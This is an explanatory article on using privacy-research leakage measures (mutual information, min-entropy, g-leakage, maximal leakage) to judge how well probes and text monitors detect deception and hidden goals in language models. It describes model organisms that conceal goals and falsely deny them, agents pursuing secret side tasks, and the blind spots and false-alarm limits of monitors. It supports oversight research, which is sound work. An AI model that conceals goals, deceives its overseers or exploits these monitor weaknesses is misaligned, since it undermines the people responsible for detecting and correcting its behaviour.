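# Measuring what AI monitors can detect with information-leakage measures from privacy research

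## What would it mean to measure how much a monitor can detect?

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes layers of intermediate vectors (lists of numbers) called activations. Some properties that matter to the people who deploy a model may never show in its text, such as whether an answer is a lie or whether training has left the model with a goal that its answers conceal. A monitor is a system that takes in a model's text or activations and flags one such property.

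Researchers mostly evaluate monitors by their scores on test sets. Privacy researchers have long measured how much the data available to an observer reveals about a secret, and proved what that amount implies for every possible observer. Applied to monitors, this approach would measure how much a model's activations reveal about a hidden property, and how much of that a particular monitor detects.

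### Monitors and their scores

A text monitor is usually a second language model instructed to read the transcript and return a verdict or a suspicion score. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) sorts text monitors by whether they read the prompt alone, the prompt with the model's written reasoning, or the prompt with the final response. Here, X stands for the prompt, Z for the reasoning, R for the response, and T for everything the overseer (the person or team responsible for watching the model) can read at the time of judgement.

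A probe is a small classifier that works on the activations, A, instead. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in one layer's activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples. Some probes are larger. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on activations from six layers across the whole last exchange between user and model.

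The case for examining a model's internals is clearest in a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden property. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) describes one that puts the word "incidentally" into every answer about physics. When a text monitor questions it, the model convincingly denies having any such goal unless the questioner supplies a password. A monitor that sees only those denials has no evidence of the goal.

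Scoring works the same way for both kinds of monitor. Suppose a probe scores ten answers, five of them lies. The lies get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the honest answers get 0.75, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the probe flags four of the five lies, a true positive rate of 80%, and one of the five honest answers, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.78 removes the false alarm but misses two more lies, lowering the true positive rate to 40%.

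The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all thresholds at once. It is the chance that a randomly drawn lie scores higher than a randomly drawn honest answer, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a lie and S⁻ the score of an honest answer. The ten answers make 25 pairs of a lie with an honest answer. The lie scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. Random scoring would give 0.5.

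A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would choose. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe on an AI agent exposed to malicious instructions hidden in its tools' output, with ten attempts per case. The probe's AUROC was 0.92. But at a threshold set in advance, meant to keep alarms from safe attempts to at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious goal at least once. Repeated attempts also make false alarms more likely. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a case with ten safe attempts has a 40% chance of at least one.

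The two kinds of monitor are now close, at least on AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested both on agents with secret instructions to pursue a side task in the SHADE-Arena scenarios. Their best probe reached 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

Such figures don't show whether a better monitor was possible. An AUROC of 0.84 could come from a poor probe on activations that contain a lot of information about lying, or from a flawless probe on activations that contain little. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring how much information about lying the activations contain.

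### Information in bits

Let Y be the hidden property, here whether an answer is a lie. Entropy measures the uncertainty about Y before anyone has looked at anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. If half of all answers are lies, H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, H(Y) is only about 0.08 bits, since "honest" is nearly always the right guess.

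The conditional entropy H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the activations and draws the correct conclusions from them. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

Mutual information is zero exactly when Y and A are statistically independent, and it can never exceed H(Y). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) illustrates the extremes with two kinds of written reasoning and two kinds of output. If all four combinations are equally common, reading the reasoning doesn't reduce uncertainty about the output, and the mutual information is zero. If only the two matching combinations occur, half the time each, the reasoning reveals the output and the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information is also zero when a model cheats every time, because the output is constant, even though a monitor that always raised the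 alarm would always be right. Mutual information measures how much uncertainty is resolved, and there is hardly any to resolve when cheating is universal or very rare. Two monitors' scores in bits are therefore comparable only if the property is equally common in both tests.

Suppose the same ten answers give the exact proportions of a large population. The flag at threshold 0.5 is then correct four times in five, for lies and honest answers alike, and carries 0.28 bits about Y. If the probe instead reports three bands, it carries 0.36 bits: high (two lies), middle (two lies and one honest answer) and low (one lie and four honest answers). The flag carries less information because it merges the high and middle bands into "flagged". Anyone with the band can work out the flag, but a flagged answer could have come from either of those two bands.

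The data-processing inequality states the general rule. If a score S depends on Y only through the activations, which mathematicians write as the chain Y → A → S, then

I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; A),

with equality only when S preserves everything in A that bears on Y. No processing of the activations, whether by a threshold or by an enormous neural network, adds information about Y. Processing can make information easier to extract, which matters to a monitor of limited power, and researchers measure that separately as usable information: the information that a specified class of predictors can extract.

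An overseer usually has the transcript already and wants to know what the activations would add. Conditional mutual information answers that by giving the observer T from the start:

I(Y; A | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, A).

One experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes close to isolating what a monitor can learn from activations. Two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, and one of them is lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning, which left transcripts of identical structure. If each model contributes the same number of transcripts and nothing in the text indicates which model wrote it, H(Y | T) is one bit, and a monitor can do better than chance only by using the activations. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

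### The overseer in the attacker's place

*Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, 2012) describes a privacy problem that carries over almost directly to monitoring. Alice holds data that correlate with a secret S, such as her age group or salary. She releases a distorted version of the data, U, to Bob, who provides a service. Bob is "honest but curious", meaning that he does not interfere but tries to infer S from U. Alice wants U to be accurate enough for the service and to disclose as little about S as possible.

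To measure the disclosure, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz have Bob assign a probability to every possible value of the secret and give him a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability he assigned to the true value. Before the release, Bob does best by stating the known base rates, and his average penalty is H(S). After the release, his lowest average penalty is H(S | U). The reduction, H(S) − H(S | U), is the mutual information I(S; U). Mutual information thus measures what an observer gains under one particular way of scoring guesses. If an overseer is scored the same way on the probability that an answer is a lie, seeing the activations lowers the best average penalty by I(Y; A) bits per answer, where Y is whether the answer is a lie and A is the activations.

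| Privacy | Monitoring |
|---|---|
| The secret, S | The model's hidden property, Y |
| The released data, U | The activations, A |
| What the attacker already knows | The transcript, T, and the base rate of Y |
| The attacker | The overseer |
| An attack | A monitor, such as a probe |
| The mechanism that turns private data into a release | The model's own computation, as training has shaped it |
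| Leakage, I(S; U) | I(Y; A), or I(Y; A \| T) for what the text does not already disclose |

Mutual information is one of several ways to measure leakage. *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (2018) treats it as the leading information-theoretic measure, but privacy researchers also use g-leakage, which weights each decision by its value, and maximal leakage, which measures the gain in guessing any function of the secret.

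Monitors also differ in their level of access, as privacy attackers do. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) surveys privacy attacks on machine learning and recasts them as games between a challenger and an adversary. It distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only send queries to a model and see the replies, from white-box attackers, who can inspect its internals. Roughly the same distinction separates text monitors, which read what a model writes, from probes, which read its internals. Salem and colleagues also insist on subtracting what an attacker could achieve with prior knowledge alone. Overseers need to do the same for monitors, because where one answer in a hundred is a lie, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

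Two rows of the table, the mechanism and the secret, fit less well. Alice designs her mechanism and chooses its mathematical properties, whereas activations are a by-product of training that nobody designs to disclose or conceal lying. The secret is also harder to establish, because there is no record of what a model believes or intends, as there is of Alice's salary. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid having to judge intent by labelling only "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They attribute a belief to the model on any of three grounds: clear evidence earlier in the conversation, a different answer once the researchers remove the pressure to lie, or training in which the model could succeed only by learning the fact. This gives a workable definition of Y, on which every measurement in bits depends.

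### Upper bounds for privacy, lower bounds for oversight

The larger difference is that privacy engineers want to prove an upper bound on what any possible attack could learn, while overseers want to prove a lower bound on what the monitor they actually run detects.

Both kinds of bound appear in work on differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how far a change to one training record can shift the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. The number ε (epsilon) sets this limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) explain in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that a mathematical proof gives an upper bound on ε, but the bound may be loose and the analysis or code may contain errors. Auditors therefore attack the algorithm and use their success rate to derive a lower bound. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two records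 goes into the training data, and an attacker who sees the output identifies the right one 80% of the time. Ignoring sampling error, ε must be at least ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. An attacker can be right at most about 73% of the time when ε is 1, so this result would disprove a developer's claim that the algorithm satisfies that limit.

The attack's 80% would worry a privacy engineer, but an overseer would welcome the same result from a probe telling a lie from an honest answer. The result also gives a lower bound for the activations, because by the data-processing inequality they must carry at least as much information as a monitor's verdicts do. In the experiment with the two denials, the probe had a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 3%. On an even mix of lies and honest answers, that works out to 0.74 bits, so I(Y; A | T) was at least about 0.74 of a possible 1 bit.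 However, all the lies in this test came from the first model and all the honest answers from the second, so any difference between the two networks would count as information about lying. Still, the probe was not trained on examples of these two models to tell them apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on other conversations, in which the transcript itself settles whether a statement is false.

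In the same way, privacy guarantees become limits on monitoring. If a theorem showed that a model's activations when it lies and when it is honest satisfy an ε of 0.1, no monitor, however powerful, could correctly classify more than about 52.5% of an even mix of the two. A guarantee this strong would be desirable for a hospital's patient records, but it would make probes on those activations nearly useless to an overseer.

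Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz assume that Bob has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the secret and the release are related. This assumption is cautious for privacy, because real attackers will do worse, but optimistic for oversight, because an actual probe may gain far less than I(Y; A), the information an ideal observer would gain. A weak attack or probe makes a leak look smaller than it is. In privacy, people come to harm as a result, while in oversight the error only makes the overseer too pessimistic about what monitoring could do. The dangerous error for an overseer is to overestimate the leak, which can happen if, say, the lies in a test set are longer than the honest answers and the probe has picked up on length. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for length and number of messages in their training data.

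### Where the idea stands

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has included a closely related question in the research agenda for the Alignment Project, an international fund that began in 2025. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, which covers one of the fund's research areas, calls for mathematical proofs of how much an AI system could conceal or disclose about its own conduct. It lists entropy and channel capacity (the most information that a channel can carry) among the tools. Its specific problems concern messages hidden in a model's text and backdoors, meaning misbehaviour that only a particular trigger brings out. Lie detection from activations is covered separately in UK AISI's *Interpretability*, which includes, among other things, the question of whether researchers can separate a model's representation of "intent to deceive" from its representation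 of truth, but does not frame the problem in terms of information. Measuring leakage from activations falls somewhere between the two areas. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, applications are now closed, and the institute thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

Published work already uses some of these measures to study monitors. Anwar and colleagues use mutual information to analyse monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they reward models in training for reasoning that is informative about the final response. Their analysis assumes that Y is a function of the prompt and the response, as when Y is whether a piece of code merely games its tests. A concealed goal does not fit that assumption, since two models with different goals can give the same response. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear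 whether their framework extends to properties of the model itself. Gao applies conditional mutual information directly to activations, to state when they can add nothing to what an observer already has. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) generalises usable information and applies it to messages that a model hides in its text.

Membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in a model's training data, has so far served mainly as an analogy for monitoring. The statistical task is much the same, since both require turning a score into a yes-or-no answer with few false alarms. But in the standard game that Salem and colleagues describe, the challenger flips a coin to decide whether the example comes from the training data, and so knows the right answer. Someone testing a monitor for deception knows the answer for certain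 only when using a model organism or a planted lie.

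## Which privacy measure of leakage fits a monitor's task?

A monitor can look useful under one measure of leakage and worthless under another because the measures rest on different assumptions about the observer, mainly about what the observer wants to guess and the penalty for a wrong guess. Researchers in privacy and computer security developed these measures with attackers in mind, so applying them to an AI monitor, as in the example below, is an analogy.

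### A monitor for rare deception

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are deceptive, and that a monitor flags 50% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the honest ones. In 10,000 answers, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

A flag raises the probability of deception from 1% to 50/545, or about 9.2%. The absence of a flag lowers it to 50/9,455, or about 0.5%. The monitor's verdict is therefore informative, even though about nine in ten flagged answers are honest.

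Let F be the monitor's verdict and Y, as before, whether the answer is deceptive. Before the verdict, the uncertainty H(Y) is 0.0808 bits. After a flag it is 0.442 bits, which is higher, because 9.2% is closer to an even chance than 1% is. Without a flag it is 0.0476 bits. Weighting the two outcomes by how often they occur gives

H(Y | F) ≈ 0.0545 × 0.442 + 0.9455 × 0.0476 ≈ 0.0691 bits,

so I(Y; F) ≈ 0.0808 − 0.0691 ≈ 0.012 bits.

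For an overseer who reports probabilities and is scored with du Pin Calmon and Fawaz's logarithmic penalty, the monitor's verdict lowers the best average penalty by about 14%. But most overseers instead have to decide whether to stop an answer, and neither figure shows whether the monitor improves those decisions.

### An attacker with one guess

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much programs reveal about their secret inputs. By the late 2000s, its researchers were converging on Claude Shannon's measures, entropy and mutual information. Smith argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that this was a mistake. Smith wrote that if an attack leaks x bits according to a theory, then x should help in calculating a bound on the resulting threat. Smith was concerned with an attacker who gets one chance to guess the secret.

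Smith's counterexample compares two programs that take a secret 64-bit number, with every value equally likely. The first outputs the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise outputs 1. The second always outputs the last nine bits. By mutual information, the first leaks 8.17 bits and the second leaks 9, so the second looks slightly worse. But an attacker who sees the output can guess the secret an eighth of the time with the first program, and only about once in 36 quadrillion attempts with the second. Mutual information ranks the programs in the wrong order for this attacker because it is an average, so revealing 64 bits an eighth of the time counts about the same as revealing 8 bits every time.

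Smith proposed measuring the threat directly. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its likeliest value, which is the chance that the best single guess is right:

V(Y) = max_y p(y).

After the observer has seen F, that chance is on average

V(Y | F) = Σ_f p(f) max_y p(y | f).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂[V(Y | F) / V(Y)], so a leakage of ℓ bits means that the observation multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 2^ℓ. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits, while the nine-bit program still leaks 9.

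The monitor's min-entropy leakage is zero. Without the monitor, the best guess is always "honest", which is right for 9,900 answers in 10,000. With the monitor, "honest" is still the best guess whether or not an answer is flagged. It is right for 495 of the 545 flagged answers and 9,405 of the 9,455 unflagged ones. The total is again 9,900, so V(Y | F) = V(Y) = 0.99 and the leakage is log₂ 1 = 0. The leakage rises above zero only if "deceptive" becomes the better guess after a flag. At a base rate of 1%, this requires the monitor to flag deceptive answers at more than 99 times the rate of honest ones.

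Medical tests for rare diseases have the same problem. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes a cancer test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive for 7% of healthy people. If one person in 125 has the cancer, only about 9% of those who test positive are ill. "No cancer" is the best guess whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. A doctor would still want the test, because a positive result is a good reason to examine the patient further.

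Even more oddly, a single flag can have negative leakage. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) gives the traditional definition of an output's leakage as the observer's best expected gain after seeing the output, minus the best expected gain before. The best guess is right 91% of the time after a flag, compared with 99% beforehand, so the monitor's most useful output has a leakage of about −8 percentage points.

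Smith recognised that one number could not describe every threat. A program that always reveals all but the last three bits has almost the same min-entropy leakage as the all-or-nothing program, about 61 bits. The first program is clearly worse if the attacker has several guesses. The all-or-nothing program might be worse if a wrong guess triggers an alert, because the attacker can tell when the output is the whole secret and guess only then. The ranking therefore depends on what the attacker can do and what happens after a wrong guess.

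### Putting a value on each decision

In 2012 several researchers, Smith among them, introduced g-leakage, which makes those assumptions explicit. The observer chooses an action w from a set of options, and a gain function g(w, y) gives the value of that action when the secret is y. Before seeing anything, an observer who chooses well can expect

V_g(Y) = max_w Σ_y p(y) g(w, y).

After seeing F, the observer can choose a different action for each outcome and expect

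V_g(Y | F) = Σ_f max_w Σ_y p(y, f) g(w, y).

The ratio of the two (or its logarithm) is the multiplicative g-leakage, and the difference is the additive g-leakage. If the actions are guesses, with a gain of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, the logarithm of the ratio is min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions describe an observer who benefits from a nearly correct guess or has several tries. A gain function that allows several tries would suit reviewers who know that one transcript in a batch is deceptive and have time to read five.

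For a monitor it is easier to start from costs. *Self-Defense* (2024) uses the name "risk" for the expected loss of an observer who chooses the best action, the mirror image of vulnerability. Suppose that missing a deceptive answer costs 50 and raising a false alarm costs 1. Without a monitor, the overseer has two options:

- Never raise the alarm: 0.01 × 50 = 0.50 per answer.
- Always raise the alarm: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 per answer.

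The better option costs 0.50. With the monitor, the overseer can treat flagged and unflagged answers differently:

- Flagged answers: letting them pass costs 0.005 × 50 = 0.25, and raising the alarm costs 0.0495 × 1 = 0.0495. Raising the alarm is better.
- Unflagged answers: letting them pass costs 0.005 × 50 = 0.25, and raising the alarm costs 0.9405 × 1 = 0.9405. Letting them pass is better.

The expected loss is now 0.0495 + 0.25, or about 0.30. The monitor reduces the expected loss by 0.20 per answer, or 40%, although its min-entropy leakage is zero. Given the loss assigned to each kind of error, an alarm is worthwhile whenever the probability of deception exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A flag raises the probability well above 2%, but it stays far below the 50% at which "deceptive" would become the best guess.

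The same calculation works with gains. If catching a deceptive answer is worth 50, leaving an honest answer alone is worth 1, and any mistake is worth 0, the best expected gain rises from 0.99 to 1.19, again a difference of 0.20. The ratios differ, however, with the gain growing by a factor of 1.20 and the loss shrinking by a factor of 1.67. Alvim and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every gain for a given value of the secret leaves additive leakage unchanged, so the overseer's choice of zero doesn't affect the difference.

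Alvim and colleagues also show that ratios can hide how much an attacker gains. In one case, 1,000 users have random 10-bit passwords, and an attack reveals the password of one user chosen at random. For an attacker who wants all the passwords, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an attacker who wants any one password, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both ratios are 2¹⁰, so the multiplicative leakage is 10 bits either way, but the first increase is negligible and the second is almost the largest possible. Additive leakage is also in the units of the gain function, so an attacker can weigh it against the cost of the attack, and an overseer can weigh it against the cost of running a monitor. In the monitor example, the monitor is worth running if checking an answer costs less than a fifth as much as a false alarm.

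Mutual information fits the same framework. Alvim and colleagues derive it as the additive g-leakage of an observer whose action is to state probabilities, scored by the same logarithmic rule. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2020) cites the more general result that a gain function can express any measure of vulnerability that satisfies a few basic axioms. An overseer who reports mutual information or min-entropy leakage has therefore chosen a gain function, but not one based on how much each kind of error matters in the task. Min-entropy leakage, for instance, treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

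How much depends on the costs becomes clear when the price of a miss varies and a false alarm still costs 1:

| Cost of a miss | Best expected loss without the monitor | With the monitor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The pattern follows from the ratio of honest to deceptive answers. Flagged answers include 9.9 honest ones for every deceptive one, so the overseer should act on a flag only if a miss is more than 9.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Unflagged answers include 188 honest ones for every deceptive one, so if a miss is more than 188 times as bad, the overseer should raise the alarm on every answer, and the monitor's verdict again makes no difference.

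Alvim and colleagues prove that the data-processing inequality also holds for g-leakage. If the monitor is a probe and a miss incurs a loss of 50, an ideal observer therefore gains at least 0.20 per answer from seeing the activations.

### Leakage about any secret

Privacy engineers often don't know what an attacker wants. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) gives the example of someone typing over an encrypted connection that sends each keystroke separately. An eavesdropper can't read the keystrokes but can see their timing, which depends on which keys are pressed. The eavesdropper might want a password or something else, and the designer can't list every possibility.

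Maximal leakage covers them all at once. Let K be any discrete quantity that the attacker might want to guess and that is related to the observation F only through Y. For each K, compare the chance of guessing it after seeing F with the chance of guessing it blind. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such ratio. The definition involves infinitely many possible secrets, but Issa and colleagues prove that the answer has a simple form:

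L(Y → F) = log₂ Σ_f max_y p(f | y),

where the maximum covers every value of Y that can occur. For the monitor, the likelier source of a flag is a deceptive answer (0.50 against 0.05), and the likelier source of no flag is an honest answer (0.95 against 0.50). The sum is 0.50 + 0.95 = 1.45, and log₂ 1.45 is about 0.54 bits.

The guarantee is broad. Whatever the attacker wants to know, seeing the verdict multiplies the chance of guessing it by at most 1.45. Issa and colleagues show that the bound stays the same if the attacker has several guesses, needs only an approximate answer or chooses a target after seeing the output. It also limits multiplicative g-leakage for every non-negative gain function, and the factor of 1.20 in the example is indeed below 1.45. (The limit applies to gains. The factor of 1.67 by which the loss shrank is not subject to it.)

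A construction in the proof shows what kind of secret reaches the limit. It labels every deceptive answer 0, gives each honest answer a random label from 1 to 99, and has the attacker guess the label. All 100 labels are equally likely, so a blind guess is right 1% of the time. The best guess is 0 after a flag and any other label without one. These guesses are right 0.5% + 0.95% = 1.45% of the time, or 1.45 times as often as a blind guess. But no overseer cares about the random labels on honest answers. They only make each honest label as rare as deception, which cancels the effect of the base rate.

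Maximal leakage takes no account of how common deception is, as long as it can occur. The value is 0.54 bits whether one answer in two is deceptive or one in a million. This is convenient in privacy, because the designer rarely knows what the attacker already believes. For a monitor it removes one of the facts that matter most. For any monitor that gives a yes-or-no verdict and flags deceptive answers more often than honest ones, the formula reduces to log₂(1 + true positive rate − false positive rate). A monitor that flags 95% of deceptive answers and 50% of honest ones therefore has the same maximal leakage as one that flags 50% and 5%. At a base rate of 1%, the other measures separate them:

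| Measure | Flags 50% of deceptive, 5% of honest | Flags 95% of deceptive, 50% of honest |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.012 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0 | 0 |
| Maximal leakage | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Saving if a miss costs 50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Saving if a miss costs 500 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the loss from a miss is 50, the monitor with the high false positive rate is useless, because only 1.9% of the answers it flags are deceptive and an alarm becomes worthwhile at 2%. If the loss is 500, that monitor is the better of the two. Maximal leakage and min-entropy leakage can't distinguish the monitors, and mutual information ranks the same one higher whatever the loss.

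The overestimate can be far larger if the overseer doesn't specify the secret. Issa and colleagues show that when a system computes its output from the secret without randomness, maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A language model typically computes its activations from the prompt this way, so if a million prompts produce a million different sets of activations, the maximal leakage about the prompt is about 20 bits, even if none of the activations contains any sign of deception.

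One reading of maximal leakage suits a monitor. Alvim and colleagues found a gain function that reaches the maximum for any given base rate by weighting each value of the secret by the reciprocal of its probability. In their cancer example, a correct diagnosis of cancer counts 124 times as much as a correct all-clear. Issa and colleagues object that this gain function has no practical interpretation, but it has one for a monitor. At a base rate of 1%, it makes a miss count 99 times as much as a false alarm. With that weighting, an overseer without a monitor would do equally well by always raising the alarm or never raising it. Advice is most valuable at that point, and the saving in the table of costs also peaks there.

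### Who sets the costs?

Of the four measures, g-leakage fits a monitor's task best, because it can describe the decision the overseer faces. The main argument against it comes from privacy research, where Issa and colleagues hold that a leakage measure should assume as little as possible about the adversary, since a guarantee no longer holds once one of its assumptions fails. That is a good reason not to guess at an unknown attacker's motives, but a monitor's observer is the overseer, who can investigate the costs of mistakes and use what they learn. Reporting maximal leakage would avoid the choice of a gain function, but it would only give an upper limit on how useful the monitor could be to someone, and the overseer needs to know how useful it is for their own decision.

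The choice is still difficult because a monitor's value depends heavily on how often the deployed model deceives, which nobody knows. If the rate in the example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the monitor would flag about 100 honest answers for every deceptive one and would provide no benefit at a miss cost of 50.

Using the average cost of a missed deception can also mislead. Suppose that 90% of the deceptive answers are minor and cost 5 each when missed, while the other 10% are serious and cost 455. The average is still 50. If the monitor catches 55% of the minor deceptions but only 5% of the serious ones, it still catches 50% overall. Letting flagged answers pass now costs 0.0475 per answer, slightly less than the 0.0495 that the false alarms would cost, so the overseer should ignore the flags. The true and false positive rates haven't changed, but the saving of 0.20 has disappeared. A gain function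 can account for the difference in severity if Y distinguishes serious deception from minor deception and the test set contains enough of both.

Some comparisons don't require a gain function. Alvim and colleagues report a theorem that one channel leaks no more than another, for every base rate and every gain function, if and only if it can be reproduced by processing the other's output. For example, randomly discarding about 27% of the original monitor's flags and randomly flagging about 7% of its unflagged answers gives the same error rates as a weaker monitor that flags 40% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones. No overseer therefore has a reason to prefer the weaker monitor, whatever the costs of errors. But neither of the two monitors with equal maximal leakage can reproduce the other in this way, and the better choice between them depends on whether a miss costs 50 or 500.

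In such cases somebody has to decide how much weight to give a miss, and the people affected may disagree. For a company that runs a model, false alarms use up reviewers' time and interrupt customers, while the harm from a missed deception may fall on users or the public. If the company gives a miss a weight of 5, it will correctly calculate that the monitor is worthless, while a regulator who gives it a weight of 50 will correctly calculate that the monitor cuts losses by 40%. They disagree about whose losses count, which no statistical test can settle, so the party that must answer for the harm has a better claim to set the weight than the party that built the monitor. The responsible party should set it before the test, because someone who chooses afterwards can make the same monitor's reduction in losses come out anywhere from 0 to 0.45. If the testers publish the error rates for each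 kind of deception, others can repeat the calculation with their own weights and base rates.

An overseer may need only a range for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If everyone involved agrees that a miss is between 20 and 150 times as bad, the monitor reduces expected loss by at least 0.05 per answer at a base rate of 1%. The overseer needs the minimum over the plausible gain functions, whereas privacy engineers take the maximum over gain functions. The minimum over all gain functions would be zero even for a perfect monitor, because one of them gives every decision the same value.

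## What does mutual information say about the best possible monitor?

An overseer can work out how useful an existing monitor is from its error rates, the base rate of deception and how serious its mistakes would be. That calculation doesn't show whether another monitor could do better with the same evidence. Mutual information can set limits on how well any monitor could perform, because it depends only on the evidence and the property being detected. Anwar and colleagues prove several such limits for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

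### How much can reading the reasoning add?

In this framework, the property Y depends only on the prompt X and the response R. A monitor that reads only X and the reasoning Z has to predict Y without seeing R.

An ideal monitor calculates the exact probability of each value of Y from what it reads and picks the likeliest. For a prompt x and reasoning z, it is right with probability max_y p(y | x, z). With the prompt alone, it is right with probability max_y p(y | x). Let δ be the difference between the two after averaging over prompts and reasoning. Anwar and colleagues prove that

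0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

with the mutual information in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.693 nats). The gain can't be negative, because a monitor can always disregard the reasoning. The upper limit takes three steps:

1. Reading the reasoning changes the probabilities from p(y | x) to p(y | x, z). The highest probability can't rise by more than the total change, Σ_y |p(y | x, z) − p(y | x)|.
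2. Pinsker's inequality limits the total change to √(2D). Here D is the relative entropy, Σ_y p(y | x, z) ln [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)], a measure of how far one distribution is from another.
3. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality), and the average of D over prompts and reasoning is exactly I(Y; Z | X).

The limit is looser than it needs to be. Probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in one value's probability is matched by an equal total decrease in the others. The highest probability can therefore rise by at most half the total change. Using this in the first step halves the limit, to √(I(Y; Z | X) / 2).

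If the mutual information is zero, no monitor can become more accurate by reading the reasoning. But the square root makes the limit grow very quickly, and for rare properties it soon becomes too loose to be useful. In the example where 1% of answers are deceptive, suppose that the monitor's verdict stands in for Z and the prompt gives no clue. The verdict carries 0.0117 bits, or 0.0081 nats, so the bound allows a gain of up to √0.0162, or 12.7 percentage points. The true gain is zero, since "honest" is the best guess whether or not the monitor flags an answer. Even without the theorem, we know the gain can't exceed one point, because always guessing "honest" is already right 99% of the time.

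The bound is vacuous when √(2I), with I in nats, is at least the error rate of the ideal prompt-only monitor. If half of all answers are deceptive and the prompt gives no clue, this happens once the reasoning carries 0.18 bits of information about Y, out of a possible 1. If 1% are deceptive, it happens at 0.00007 bits, less than a thousandth of the uncertainty about Y.

### A floor under the error rate

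Fano's inequality starts from the uncertainty that remains after reading. Suppose that a monitor guesses a yes-or-no property and is wrong with probability e. Anyone who has its guess could recover Y by learning whether the guess is wrong. The remaining uncertainty about Y therefore can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong:

H(Y | X, Z) ≤ h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

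(For a property with κ possible values, the right-hand side also includes e log₂(κ − 1), since learning that a guess is wrong doesn't reveal which other value is right.) Anwar and colleagues turn this into the minimum information that a given accuracy requires:

I(Y; Z | X) ≥ H(Y | X) − h(e).

When the two classes are equally common and the prompt gives no clue about which one applies, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.119 bits of mutual information, 90% requires at least 0.531 bits and 99% requires at least 0.919 bits.

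In the example of rare deception, Fano's inequality gives a bound much closer to the true minimum error. The verdict leaves 0.0691 bits of uncertainty, so the error rate must be at least about 0.8%, and the true minimum is 1%. Halving that error to 0.5% would take at least 0.035 bits of information, three times what the verdict carries. This lower bound on information is vacuous if H(Y | X) is no greater than h(e). For instance, at a base rate of 1%, a monitor needs no information to be 99% accurate.

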